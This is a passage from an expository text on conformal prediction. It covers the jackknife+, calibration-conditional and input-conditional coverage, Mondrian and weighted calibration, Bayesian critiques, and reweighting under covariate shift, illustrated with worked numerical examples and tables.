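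Conformalized quantile regression avoids this by estimating the two ends of the interval directly. Let low(x) and high(x) be the model's estimates of, say, the 5% and 95% quantiles of the label for input x. The score is

s(x, y) = max{low(x) − y, y − high(x)}.

The score is the distance from y to the nearer end of the estimated interval, positive if y is outside the interval and negative if y is inside. Suppose a weather model estimates 10 to 20 degrees for a day in April and 24 to 28 for a day in July. An actual April temperature of 22 scores 2, and one of 15 scores −5. If the threshold from the calibration data is 1.5, the model's intervals were too narrow, and the corrected ones are 8.5 to 21.5 and 22.5 to 29.5. If the threshold is −0.5, they were too wide, and the April interval shrinks to 10.5 to 19.5. The April interval stays wider than the July one in either case, because calibration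 moves the ends of both by the same amount.

A prediction set can consist of more than one interval. Suppose a parcel takes about one day by van and about five days by post, and the shop doesn't know which it will be. A single forecast of three days would need an interval from roughly 0.5 to 5.5 days, and most times in that range almost never occur. For such cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose making two forecasts and using the distance to the nearer one as the score. With forecasts of one and five days and a threshold of 0.5, the set is 0.5 to 1.5 days or 4.5 to 5.5 days, a total length of 2 days instead of 5.

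### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, uses every labelled case for both training and calibration. For each candidate answer y, the user labels the new input y, adds it to the n labelled cases, trains the model on all n + 1 cases and computes a score for each. The candidate y stays in the prediction set if the new case's score is at most the k-th smallest of the other n scores, with the same k as before.

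Calibrating on training data is usually a mistake, but it works here because the new case is in the training data too. When the candidate is the correct answer, the n + 1 cases are the real ones, and training has treated them all alike. The model may overfit them, but it overfits the new case as much as the others, so the new score is again equally likely to be in any position. The results for wrong candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

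Here the premise about the score restricts how the model can be trained, since training must not depend on the order of the cases. A procedure that memorises every case in its list except the last would violate this. The new case always comes last, so its score is nonzero while all the others are zero, and coverage is zero for a continuous label. Giving recent cases more weight is a more realistic violation. Training can include random steps as long as the procedure gives the same distribution of models for every order of the data.

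In a toy example, four cases have the labels 2, 4, 6 and 8 and no inputs. The model predicts the average of its training labels, the score is the distance from that average, and α is 0.2. The rank is then ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so a candidate stays unless it is further from the average than all four labels. The naive method trains on the four labels, gets an average of 5 and a largest distance of 3, and returns the interval from 2 to 8. Full conformal prediction includes the candidate in the average. With the candidate 10, the average is 6, and both 10 and 2 are 4 away from it, so 10 stays. With the candidate 11, the average is 6.2, and 11 is 4.8 away while 2 is 4.2 away, so 11 is out. The same calculation at the lower end gives 0, so the set runs from 0 to 10.

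If the user had trained on two of the four labels and calibrated on the other two, the set would have contained every number, because the split method needs at least four calibration cases for 80% coverage. So the full method can help a great deal when labelled data are scarce. According to Barber and colleagues, it often gives more precise intervals than the split method, though not always.

Full conformal prediction takes far more computation than the split method. With 1,000 test points and 100 trial values for each, the user has to train the model 100,000 times instead of once. Shortcuts exist for some simple methods, such as least squares and the lasso.

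### The jackknife+

The jackknife is older and lies between the two. For each of the n cases, the user trains a model on all the others and records its error on the case left out, so no model is tested on a case it was trained on. The interval is the prediction of a model trained on all n cases, plus or minus the k-th smallest error. In the toy example, the average without the 2 is 6, so the error on the 2 is 4. The four errors are 4, 1.33, 1.33 and 4, and the interval is 5 ± 4, or 1 to 9.

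The plain jackknife has no coverage guarantee. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) gives the reason: the final model is trained on one more case than the models used to compute the errors, so its error on the test point isn't quite comparable with theirs. This is usually harmless, but Barber and colleagues construct a training procedure that always does worse with n cases than with n − 1, for which the jackknife's coverage is zero. In more realistic simulations, its coverage was extremely poor for least squares when the number of cases was close to the number of input variables, a setting where a single case can change the fit completely.

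Their jackknife+ makes a small change by having each of the n models predict the test point. The user adds each model's error to its prediction to get n upper values and subtracts the error to get n lower values. The upper end of the interval is the k-th smallest upper value, and the lower end is the k-th largest lower value. In the toy example, the upper values are 10, 6.67, 6 and 8 and the lower values are 2, 4, 3.33 and 0, so the interval is 0 to 10, the same as for full conformal prediction.

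The jackknife+ is guaranteed to cover at a rate of at least 1 − 2α, so at least 80% when the user asks for 90%. The proof treats the n + 1 cases, including the test point, as players in a tournament. For each pair, a model trained on all the other cases predicts both, and the case with the larger error wins the match. If the interval misses the test point, the test point has won at least (1 − α)(n + 1) matches. With 100 cases in all and α = 0.1, that means at least 90 wins and so at most 9 losses. At most 19 cases can have such a record, because 20 of them would play 190 matches among themselves, each with a loser, but could have at most 180 losses in total. By exchangeability, the test point is equally likely to be any of the 100 cases, so the interval misses it with probability below 20%.

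Barber and colleagues construct data and a training procedure for which the coverage comes close to 1 − 2α, so the factor of 2 is not an artefact of the proof. In practice coverage usually stays near 1 − α, and they prove that it must if removing one training case barely changes the predictions. The table compares the methods and gives their intervals for the labels 2, 4, 6 and 8 at α = 0.2.

| Method | Models to train | Guaranteed coverage | Interval |
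|---|---|---|---|
| Training errors reused | 1 | none | 2 to 8 |
| Split, half the data each | 1 | 1 − α | all numbers |
| Full conformal | one per candidate and test point | 1 − α | 0 to 10 |
| Jackknife | n + 1 | none | 1 to 9 |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α | 0 to 10 |

The jackknife+ uses the same n models for every test point, so with 500 labelled cases the user trains 500 models once. If that is too many, a variant called CV+ leaves out a block of cases at a time. With ten blocks, the user trains ten models, and the coverage guarantee for 1,000 cases at α = 0.1 drops from 80% to about 78%. The intervals tend to be slightly wider because each model has fewer training cases.

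Running the jackknife+ at half the error level guarantees the full 1 − α coverage in the worst case, but gives wider intervals. Barber and colleagues also offer a version that extends the range of the n predictions by the k-th smallest error on each side. It guarantees 1 − α, but they find its intervals generally too wide in practice.

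## What the guarantee averages over

Marginal coverage of 90% is an average over every calibration set the user might have drawn and every test point that might arrive. A hospital has one particular calibration set, and each of its patients has particular symptoms. The coverage theorem does not imply that the prediction sets will be right for 90% of this hospital's future patients, that they will be right for 90% of patients like the one in the room, or that a doctor who has seen a set should be 90% sure of it. People tend to read the 90% in these narrower ways. The first claim is easy to secure with enough data, the second is impossible in its strict form, and statisticians still argue about the third.

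### Coverage for one calibration set

*Calibration-conditional coverage* is the share of future cases that the sets will cover, given the calibration data the user has. For the message classifier, it is the share of all future messages whose correct label scores at most 0.55, the 8th smallest of the nine calibration scores. This share is above 80% if the nine messages happened to be hard, because hard messages raise the threshold, and below 80% if they happened to be easy.

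If the messages are i.i.d. and the scores never tie, the size of this effect doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. For each of the nine calibration scores, some share of all possible messages scores no higher. These nine shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 8th smallest of them. It falls below 70% exactly when at least eight of the nine shares are below 0.7, which has probability 9 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3 + 0.7⁹, or about 0.196. A user who asked for 80% coverage therefore has about a one in five chance of getting less than 70%, and the coverage stays the same until the next calibration.

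In general, calibration-conditional coverage follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For whole numbers a and b, Beta(a, b) is the distribution of the a-th smallest of a + b − 1 uniform random numbers, and its mean is a/(a+b). For the classifier, the distribution is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 80%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general result and show that ties can only increase coverage. The standard deviation is roughly √(α(1−α)/(n+2)), so halving it takes about four times as many calibration cases. With α = 0.1, it is about 0.03 for 100 cases and 0.0095 for 1,000.

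The table applies the law at α = 0.1. The last two columns concern a stricter threshold, described below.

| Calibration cases | Usual rank of threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Rank for 90% coverage with 90% confidence | Average coverage at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th | 8.3 points | 20% | none | 100% (all labels kept) |
| 50 | 46th | 4.1 points | 11% | 49th | 96.1% |
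| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 5.5% | 95th | 94.1% |
| 200 | 181st | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 186th | 92.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.95 points | under 0.001% | 913th | 91.2% |

A user who calibrates once can ask for a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, not only on average. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives such a guarantee, using a target coverage 1 − α and a limit δ on the probability that the calibration set leads to coverage below the target. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, that probability equals the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k. The user picks the smallest k for which it is at most δ. With 100 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 95th smallest score rather than the 91st, which is enough for average coverage.

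Vovk also gives a method that runs the ordinary recipe at the error level α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and needs no binomial table. It is cruder than the exact rule. For α = δ = 0.1 and 1,000 cases, it puts the threshold at rank 935, where 913 is enough, and it fails with 115 cases or fewer. The exact rule needs at least 22 cases for those values, and 59 for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The ordinary recipe needs only 9 and 19 for the same coverage levels.

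Exchangeability alone does not keep calibration-conditional coverage near the marginal level. Suppose the scores are a random shuffle of the numbers 1 to 10. The first nine are the calibration scores, and they determine the tenth, the test score. With α = 0.2, the prediction set covers the test point if its score is 8 or lower and misses it if its score is 9 or 10. Marginal coverage is 80%, as guaranteed, but calibration-conditional coverage is always either 0% or 100%.

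The law also fails for full conformal prediction, even with i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos and colleagues build a score for which, with probability close to α over the draw of the labelled data, every future prediction set misses the true label. They sort the inputs into n equally likely bins and make each case's score depend on the sum of the bin numbers of all the other cases. For any new case, the others are the same n labelled cases, so all new cases get the same score. They call the construction highly degenerate, and full conformal prediction may behave well with ordinary scores, but no theorem guarantees that it will for every score.

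### Two complaints about small calibration sets

The spread matters most where labelled data are scarce, as they often are in medicine. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual guarantee assumes a workflow that clinics do not follow. It describes average coverage over repeated recalibrations on fresh data, but a clinic calibrates once, or rarely, and then uses the same threshold for many patients. The claim that the theory holds for calibration sets of any size may therefore lead clinicians to trust calibration sets that are far too small.

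One experiment measured how coverage varies between calibrations, using a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. The model was trained on 10,000 images and calibrated many times on small batches with a target of 90%, and the coverage of each calibration was measured on a separate set. The average was above 90% at every batch size. But with batches of 10 images, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only at 200. The Beta law predicts 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, for batches of 10, so the experiment mostly confirms that the law describes real images well.

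The complaint about the workflow seems right, but Kladny and colleagues go slightly too far in writing that the marginal guarantee has no implications for a single calibration. If the miss rate averages at most 10% over calibration sets, it can exceed 50% for at most one set in five, whatever the data distribution. That bound is weak, and the Beta law is a better choice for i.i.d. data. Kladny and colleagues also consider calibration-conditional guarantees practically useful only for very large calibration sets. But with 200 cases, 90% confidence of at least 90% coverage requires raising average coverage only from 90% to 92.5%, which many clinics could accept. With 50 cases the required increase is much larger, and with 10 no threshold can provide that confidence.

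Engineers have the same problem with surrogate models, which are fast learned approximations of slow simulations. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) give the example of an aircraft designer who wants to know the model's error in each region of the structure. The full data set may be large, but some regions contain very few simulated points, which leaves little data for answering questions about those inputs. The paper replaces the bound on average coverage with a probability statement about the coverage of the designer's particular predictor. For large calibration sets, this statement agrees with the standard guarantee.

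### Coverage for a given input

Suppose a model forecasts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. For 90% of patients, the error is spread evenly between 0 and 5 mmHg, and for the other 10% it is spread evenly between 5 and 15. With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.1, the threshold is 5, so every patient gets an interval of the forecast ± 5. This covers everyone in the first group and no one in the second. Marginal and calibration-conditional coverage are both 90%, and more calibration data would not improve coverage for the second group.

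*Input-conditional coverage* is the coverage among cases that share an input value, such as patients with the same age, history and symptoms. Patients would want this to be 90%. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out that a doctor can be wrong about every patient under 25 and still meet a marginal guarantee, if coverage among older patients is high enough. Vovk gives the example of a method with an error rate of 10% for men and 0% for women. Both could object to an overall figure of 5%, which is too low for men and too high for women.

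If the inputs take only a few values, the user can solve the problem by calibrating separately for each value. Most inputs vary too much for this. Few patients share an exact combination of weight, blood pressure and test results, and two photographs are almost never identical.

### Why no method can promise it

Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman before him, proved that no useful method can have input-conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. In the form that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, the theorem concerns any method, conformal or not, that satisfies

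P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and almost every input x. If the actual distribution gives no single input value a positive probability, then for every input x and every label y, the set C(x) contains y with probability at least 1 − α.

Each label, however implausible, is therefore in the set at least 90% of the time. With three labels, the sets contain at least 2.7 labels on average, which is no better than ignoring the data and including each label with probability 0.9. With numerical labels, the set has infinite length with probability at least 0.9.

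The proof uses a distribution that the method can't tell apart from the real one.

1. Pick any input x and any label y, say a patient who weighs 71.38264 kg and a fall in blood pressure of 900 mmHg.
2. Change the population slightly. With a tiny probability ε, a case is now exactly this patient with exactly this outcome, and otherwise it comes from the original population.
3. In the changed population, the input x always comes with the label y, because the original population produces x with probability zero. The method promised coverage for every distribution, so its set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α.
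4. A sample of n cases from the changed population includes the planted case with probability at most nε. With 1,000 cases and ε of one in a billion, that is one in a million. Apart from that, samples from the two populations look the same, so the method must behave the same on both.
5. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the set at x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α under the original population too.

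By the theorem, a method that guarantees input-conditional coverage for erratic distributions must also give wide intervals for smooth ones. Narrower intervals require a weaker guarantee. A user who assumes that the outcome changes smoothly with the input can get input-conditional coverage in the limit of large samples, and Vovk notes that the Gaussian linear model allows useful sets with exact coverage. Both approaches give up the distribution-free guarantee that made conformal prediction attractive, so their coverage is only as reliable as the assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility proofs for estimating the mean or median label at a given input.

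### Protecting only large groups

Barber and colleagues set a more modest aim, which is 95% coverage in every group of patients that makes up at least 10% of the population. A simple way to get this is to run an ordinary method at 99.5% coverage. It then misses at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if all of those belong to one group of 10%, the miss rate in that group is at most 5%.

This solution is crude because it widens everybody's intervals to protect groups that may not need protection. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Suppose the labels follow a bell curve around their average with standard deviation σ. Someone who knew this could cover 95% of labels at every input with intervals 3.92σ wide. A method that protects all groups of 10% under every distribution needs intervals averaging at least 5.61σ, the width of a 99.5% interval.

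This is because "every group" includes some very odd ones. Suppose all the cases, including the test point, are drawn from a list of ten billion cases that was itself drawn from the population. With 1,000 calibration cases, the chance of drawing any case twice is at most about 1 in 20,000, so the method would perform almost the same if the cases came directly from the population. If no two cases on the list share an input, any selection of them can be defined as a group by inputs alone. One such group is the 10% of cases that the method is most likely to miss. The method has to cover 95% of that group, so it can miss only about 0.5% of all cases.

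Such a group doesn't matter to any real patient. Barber and colleagues suggest guaranteeing coverage only for groups of similar patients, such as all those within some distance of a given one. They adapt the split method to do this and show that how much the intervals widen depends on how complex the collection of groups is. The user must choose beforehand which groups matter.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

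The simplest version divides the cases into non-overlapping groups and calibrates each group separately. The general method is called *Mondrian conformal prediction*. A rule fixed in advance assigns each case to a group by its input, its label or both. For each candidate label of a test point, the user finds the group the point would belong to with that label and compares its score only with the calibration scores from that group.

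Exchangeability alone guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α within every group. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by fixing which positions in the list of cases belong to the group. Swapping two members doesn't change which positions those are, so the members are still exchangeable with one another, and the counting argument applies within the group.

In the blood pressure example, the threshold becomes 4.5 mmHg for the first group and 14 mmHg for the second, and coverage is 90% in both. The average half-width rises only from 5 to 5.45 mmHg, but for the patients who were previously never covered, the interval grows from ± 5 to ± 14 mmHg, which reflects how poor the forecast is for people like them.

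Grouping by label gives a coverage guarantee for each label. If only 2% of messages are orders, a classifier could miss every order and still have 98% coverage. With a separate threshold for each label, the sets contain "order" for at least 90% of the real orders. Vovk applies this to spam filters, where losing a genuine email does more harm than letting spam through, so the user may want a lower error level for genuine email than for spam.

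The disadvantage is that each group needs its own calibration data. At 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine cases gets prediction sets that contain every possible outcome. If 1,000 calibration cases fall evenly into 50 groups, each threshold depends on 20 cases, and the coverage within a group has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Combinations of characteristics, such as elderly and diabetic, also need their own groups, so ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups.

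### Guarantees for weighted averages

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), describe a whole range of targets between marginal and input-conditional coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) presents the underlying condition as a partial way round the impossibility result. It is

E[h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0,

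where 1{…} equals 1 if the set covers the label and 0 if it does not, and h is a function that gives each input a weight. If this held for every function h, it would amount to input-conditional coverage, which is out of reach. The user therefore chooses a limited class of functions.

If h is always 1, the condition gives marginal coverage. If h is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for everyone else, it gives 90% coverage for patients under 25. The class can contain functions for many groups at once, and the groups may overlap, so patients who are both elderly and diabetic don't need a separate threshold. If h is the patient's age and the class also contains the constant 1, the patients whose outcomes fall outside their prediction sets have the same average age as patients overall.

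The method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the input, such as a constant plus a multiple of age. It chooses this function by minimising the *pinball loss* over the scores. For 90% coverage, this loss weights each unit below the score nine times as heavily as each unit above it. With a constant threshold, the minimum is at the 90th percentile of the scores, as in the ordinary method. Each function added to the class adds a condition that balances covered points against missed ones. As in full conformal prediction, the fit includes the test point, so the user must refit the function for every test point.

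Gibbs and colleagues compared their method with the split method in a simulation on data whose spread varied with the input. The split method gave a band of constant width, while theirs followed the shape of the data in the regions that the chosen functions emphasised. Their method also allows very flexible function classes that can approximate any weighting. By the impossibility theorem, the guarantee for such a class can't be both exact and useful, so this flexibility requires a weaker guarantee.

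The hard part in practice is choosing the class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes a competing method, describes this method as inherently more powerful but notes that the right class is usually unknown. The paper found no natural class for corrupted photographs or wildlife camera pictures, so its comparison used a generic flexible class, with settings chosen in preliminary experiments.

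*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to weights that depend on both input and label, and bounds how far a group's coverage can deviate from the target. The bound grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the calibration set and the group get larger. It is loose, so it is more useful for seeing how the error scales than for predicting its size. For a group of 10% of the population, 10,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, one of its three terms alone allows a deviation of 24 percentage points.

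### Measuring uneven coverage

Users who can't guarantee equal coverage across inputs can still check for it. The usual measure, CovGap, is calculated by sorting test cases into groups, often with a clustering algorithm, and averaging the gaps between each group's coverage and the target. It is unreliable when the groups are small. If coverage is exactly 90% everywhere and each group has 20 test cases, chance alone produces an average gap of about 5 percentage points. Another common measure is the coverage of the worst-covered slice of the input space, which also makes coverage look more uneven than it is when there are too few test cases.

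Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, check conditional coverage by training a classifier to predict, from the input, whether a test case's set contains the right answer. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can beat always predicting 0.9. If a classifier does beat it on cases it was not trained on, coverage differs from 90% at some inputs, and the margin measures by how much.

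In the blood pressure example, always predicting 0.9 gives an average squared error of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A classifier that recognises the two groups has zero error, so the margin is 0.09. With another loss function, the margin estimates the average distance between coverage and target, which is 0.18 here. Braun and colleagues estimated this distance at about 0.076 for a standard conformal method on simulated data.

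Apart from sampling noise, a classifier can only understate how uneven coverage is, because a better one might find more. A clear margin is therefore good evidence of uneven coverage, but no margin may only mean that the classifier was weak or the test set small. The test is also limited to the inputs the classifier receives, so it will not show a difference in coverage between two wards if the ward is not recorded.

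### Before and after seeing the data

The 90%, like Shafer and Vovk's 95%, describes the procedure before anyone sees the data. In the blood pressure example, once the doctor learns that the patient is in the group with large errors, the chance that the interval of ± 5 contains the outcome is zero. Bayesian statisticians, who start from a prior belief and update it on the data, hold that decisions should depend on the updated probability.

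Snell and Griffiths (2025) object in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* that the conformal guarantee averages over data sets for a fixed true distribution, whereas the user has the data and is unsure about the distribution. The user would like a probability for the miss rate given the observed calibration scores.

Snell and Griffiths get a distribution for the miss rate from a fact about i.i.d. samples. The calibration scores divide the population into n + 1 slices, and the sizes of those slices have the same joint distribution however the scores are distributed. It is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which makes every way of dividing the population equally likely. For the nine classifier scores, the miss rate is the combined size of the two slices above 0.55. It averages 0.2 and exceeds 0.3 with probability 0.196. Ordinary conformal prediction amounts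 to keeping the average of this distribution at or below α. Snell and Griffiths recommend looking at the whole distribution, and their approach extends to losses other than a miss.

These are the same numbers as in the Beta law, so a user who wants 90% coverage with 90% confidence would pick the same threshold on either account. In the Beta law, the 90% confidence is the share of calibration sets that would give at least 90% coverage, while Snell and Griffiths treat it as a degree of belief that the calibration set at hand does.

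That change of meaning is open to question. Their bound allows for any prior about the losses between the observed values, but it uses the Dirichlet distribution for the slice sizes even after the scores are known. Someone with real prior knowledge would not do that. For example, someone who knew the score distribution could calculate each slice's size exactly, and might see that these nine messages were unusually easy. The step resembles the *fiducial* argument that Ronald Fisher proposed in 1930, which turns a probability about future data into a probability about the unknown quantity without using a prior.

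Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, place conformal prediction in this fiducial tradition and revive an objection that David Lane and William Sudderth raised in 1984. The ranking argument gives a new number the same chance of falling into each of the n + 1 gaps between the old ones. The objection applies to anyone who still believes this after seeing the old numbers, whatever they are. Datta and colleagues prove that no ordinary exchangeable probability distribution can produce such beliefs.

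The case of one old number shows why. Suppose somebody gives the second number an even chance of being larger than the first, whatever the first is, and rules out ties. For any level M, the probability that the first number is above M and the second is larger than the first is then half the probability that the first is above M. By exchangeability, the same holds with the two numbers swapped. Adding the two cases shows that the probability that both are above M equals the probability that the first is. So whenever one number is above M, the other is too, with probability 1. Since this is true for every M, the two numbers must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they never tie.

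One can keep these beliefs by dropping the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up. But anyone who does so is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look favourable once some of the data are known but together guarantee a loss.

This objection doesn't apply to people who use conformal sets only for their coverage, because they never claimed to have 90% belief in the set after every possible data set. Datta and colleagues accept that the coverage guarantee is valid, but they are concerned about people who treat the set as a summary of what they know and then update it, combine it with other evidence or apply it to a new population. Suppose the share of patients with large errors rises from 10% to 30%, and the hospital recalibrates. The single threshold rises from 5 to about 11.7 mmHg, so a patient in the first group gets an interval more than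 twice as wide, although nothing about that patient has changed. A Bayesian prediction for that patient, given a correct model, would stay the same.

Frequentists reply that the Bayesian's 90% is only as good as the model behind it. Angelopoulos and Bates write that Bayesian predictors rely on assumptions that are often unverifiable or incorrect. Like Shafer and Vovk, they would use the Bayesian model to choose the score, so that a wrong model can make the sets larger but doesn't reduce marginal coverage. Their score ranks the possible labels by their probability under the model after updating on the data. If the model is right and some technical conditions hold, no other sets with the same coverage have a lower Bayes risk, the loss a Bayesian would expect.

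*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) shows that this can be practical even for full conformal prediction. The user can fit the Bayesian model once and reweight the results to account for the added case, instead of retraining the model for every candidate label. The paper also covers hierarchical models, in which groups share information, and connects them to Mondrian calibration.

This reply preserves the average guarantee, but it still does not give the doctor a probability for the patient in the room. Datta and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a full probability model for anything that has to be updated or passed to a later stage, and applying conformal prediction at the end as a guardrail.

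## Shifts of a known form and reweighted calibration

If the mix of patients changes, a hospital can recalibrate on new labelled cases, but it may have none yet because some diagnoses take months to confirm. If it knows how the new patients differ from the old ones, it can instead reuse the old calibration data and give more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. Whether this works depends on the form of the *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the distribution of the calibration data and that of the test points.

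### Three kinds of shift

Three forms of shift have standard names, and the message classifier could meet any of them.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how often each input occurs | the distribution of labels given the input | customers move from email to chat |
| Label shift | how often each label occurs | the distribution of inputs given the label | a faulty batch raises complaints from 20% to 60% of messages, but complaints read as before |
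| Concept shift | the distribution of labels given the input | possibly the inputs | the firm starts to count refund requests as complaints instead of questions |

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, associate covariate shift with inputs that cause the label, and label shift with labels that cause the inputs. Diseases cause symptoms, so a pandemic is naturally a label shift, in which more people are ill but the illness produces the same symptoms as before.

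Label shift usually changes the distribution of labels given the input too. Suppose 90% of infected people and 10% of everyone else have a fever. If the infected share rises from 1% to 20%, the chance that a feverish patient is infected rises from about 8% to 69%. Under covariate shift, that chance would not change, so a correction designed for covariate shift can be badly wrong under label shift.

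### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore marginal coverage when only the inputs change in distribution. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is the density of its input x in the calibration distribution and q(x) its density in the test distribution. If an input is twice as common in deployment as in calibration, its weight is 2. The user then works out the threshold for each test point as follows.

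1. Add up the weights of the n calibration cases and the test point.
2. Divide each weight by this total, so that every case has a share and the shares add up to 1.
3. Place the test point's share at infinity, because its score is unknown.
4. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the shares of that score and all lower ones add up to at least 1 − α.

If all the weights are equal, each share is 1/(n+1) and the result is the ordinary threshold.

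Suppose two thirds of messages came by email and one third by chat at calibration time, so that six of the nine calibration messages are emails. The three with the largest scores, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80, are chat messages, which are shorter and harder to classify. If two thirds of messages later come by chat, an email has weight (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 and a chat message (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. For a new chat message, the total weight, including its own, is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 2 + 2 = 11. The scores up to 0.55 carry 7/11 of this weight, or 64%, and those up to 0.80 carry 9/11, or 82%. With α = 0.2, the threshold is 0.80, the smallest score at which the share reaches 80%.

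| Chat messages in deployment | Weight of an email | Weight of a chat message | New message | Share up to 0.55 | Share up to 0.80 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 | 1 | either | 80% | 90% | 0.55 |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 2 | email | 74% | 95% | 0.80 |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | 2 | chat | 64% | 82% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.7 | email | 69% | 98% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2.7 | chat | 54% | 77% | none, all labels kept |

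In the last row, the new message's own share of the weight is 2.7/11.7, or 23%, more than the 20% miss rate the user allows. The nine calibration scores together have less than 80% of the weight, so the set has to contain every label. In this example, that happens to chat messages when more than 75% of messages come by chat. To avoid this in general, the calibration weights must add up to at least 1/α − 1 times the test point's weight. With equal weights, this gives the ordinary method's minimum calibration set size.

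### Why the proof still works

The original proof relied on each of the ten cases being equally likely to be the test point. Under covariate shift they are not, but the weights give the correct probabilities. Suppose a bag holds one email and one chat message, and the share of messages that come by chat has risen from one third to two thirds. The probability of drawing the email for calibration and the chat message for the test is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the probability of the reverse is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Given this bag, the chat message is therefore the test point with probability 4/5, which is its share of the weights, 2/(2 + 0.5).

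The argument for ten cases has the same structure.

1. If a given case was the test point, the density of the whole data set is q for that case's input times p for the other nine inputs, times the density of each label given its input. This equals w for that case times p for all ten inputs, times the same label densities.
2. Everything except w is the same whichever case was the test point. The chance that a given case was the test point is therefore its weight divided by the sum of the ten weights.
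3. The test score is thus a weighted random draw from the ten scores. It is at or below their weighted 80% quantile with probability at least 80%.
4. The user doesn't know the test score and puts its share at infinity instead. This makes no difference to whether the test score is at or below the threshold, since moving a score that is already above the threshold further up leaves the threshold where it was.

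The result holds for every bag, so it also holds on average over bags. Any constant factor in w cancels in step 2, so the user needs to know the density ratio only up to a constant factor.

Tibshirani and colleagues call the general condition *weighted exchangeability*. Cases Z₁, …, Zₙ satisfy it if their joint density has the form

f(z₁, …, zₙ) = w₁(z₁) · … · wₙ(zₙ) · g(z₁, …, zₙ),

where g does not depend on the order of its inputs. With all the weight functions equal to 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Covariate shift gives every calibration case the function 1 and the test point the function w. The condition also allows some dependence between cases, because g need not be a product.

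The upper bound on coverage no longer holds after reweighting. In the ordinary method, each score has a share of 1/(n+1), so coverage can exceed the target by at most that much. After reweighting, a single score can have a very large share. In the table, when 90% of messages come by chat, chat messages get 100% coverage because their prediction sets include every possible answer.

### The airfoil experiment

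Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with five inputs such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a random quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test half so that low frequencies and high values of one other input became more common. The target coverage was 90%.

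| Test cases | Calibration | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | estimated weights | 91.0% |

To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the calibration inputs from the shifted test inputs, which requires no test labels. If the classifier gives an input the probability p̂ of being a test input, the weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). Logistic regression and random forests both gave 91.0% coverage on average, but some intervals based on random forests were much longer. The forests also sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

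The experiment was favourable to the correction because it had only five inputs, the resampling left the relation between inputs and noise unchanged, and logistic regression had exactly the right form for the shift. It shows that the correction works if its assumptions hold, and that ordinary calibration can lose 8 percentage points of coverage under a covariate shift.

### How much calibration data a shift costs

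Coverage varied more between trials in the weighted runs than in runs without a shift. A few heavily weighted cases largely determine the threshold, so the calibration set behaves like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the nine messages, this gives 6 when two thirds of messages come by chat and about 3.7 when 90% do. When Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method without a shift on a calibration set of the effective size, coverage varied almost exactly as much as in the weighted runs.

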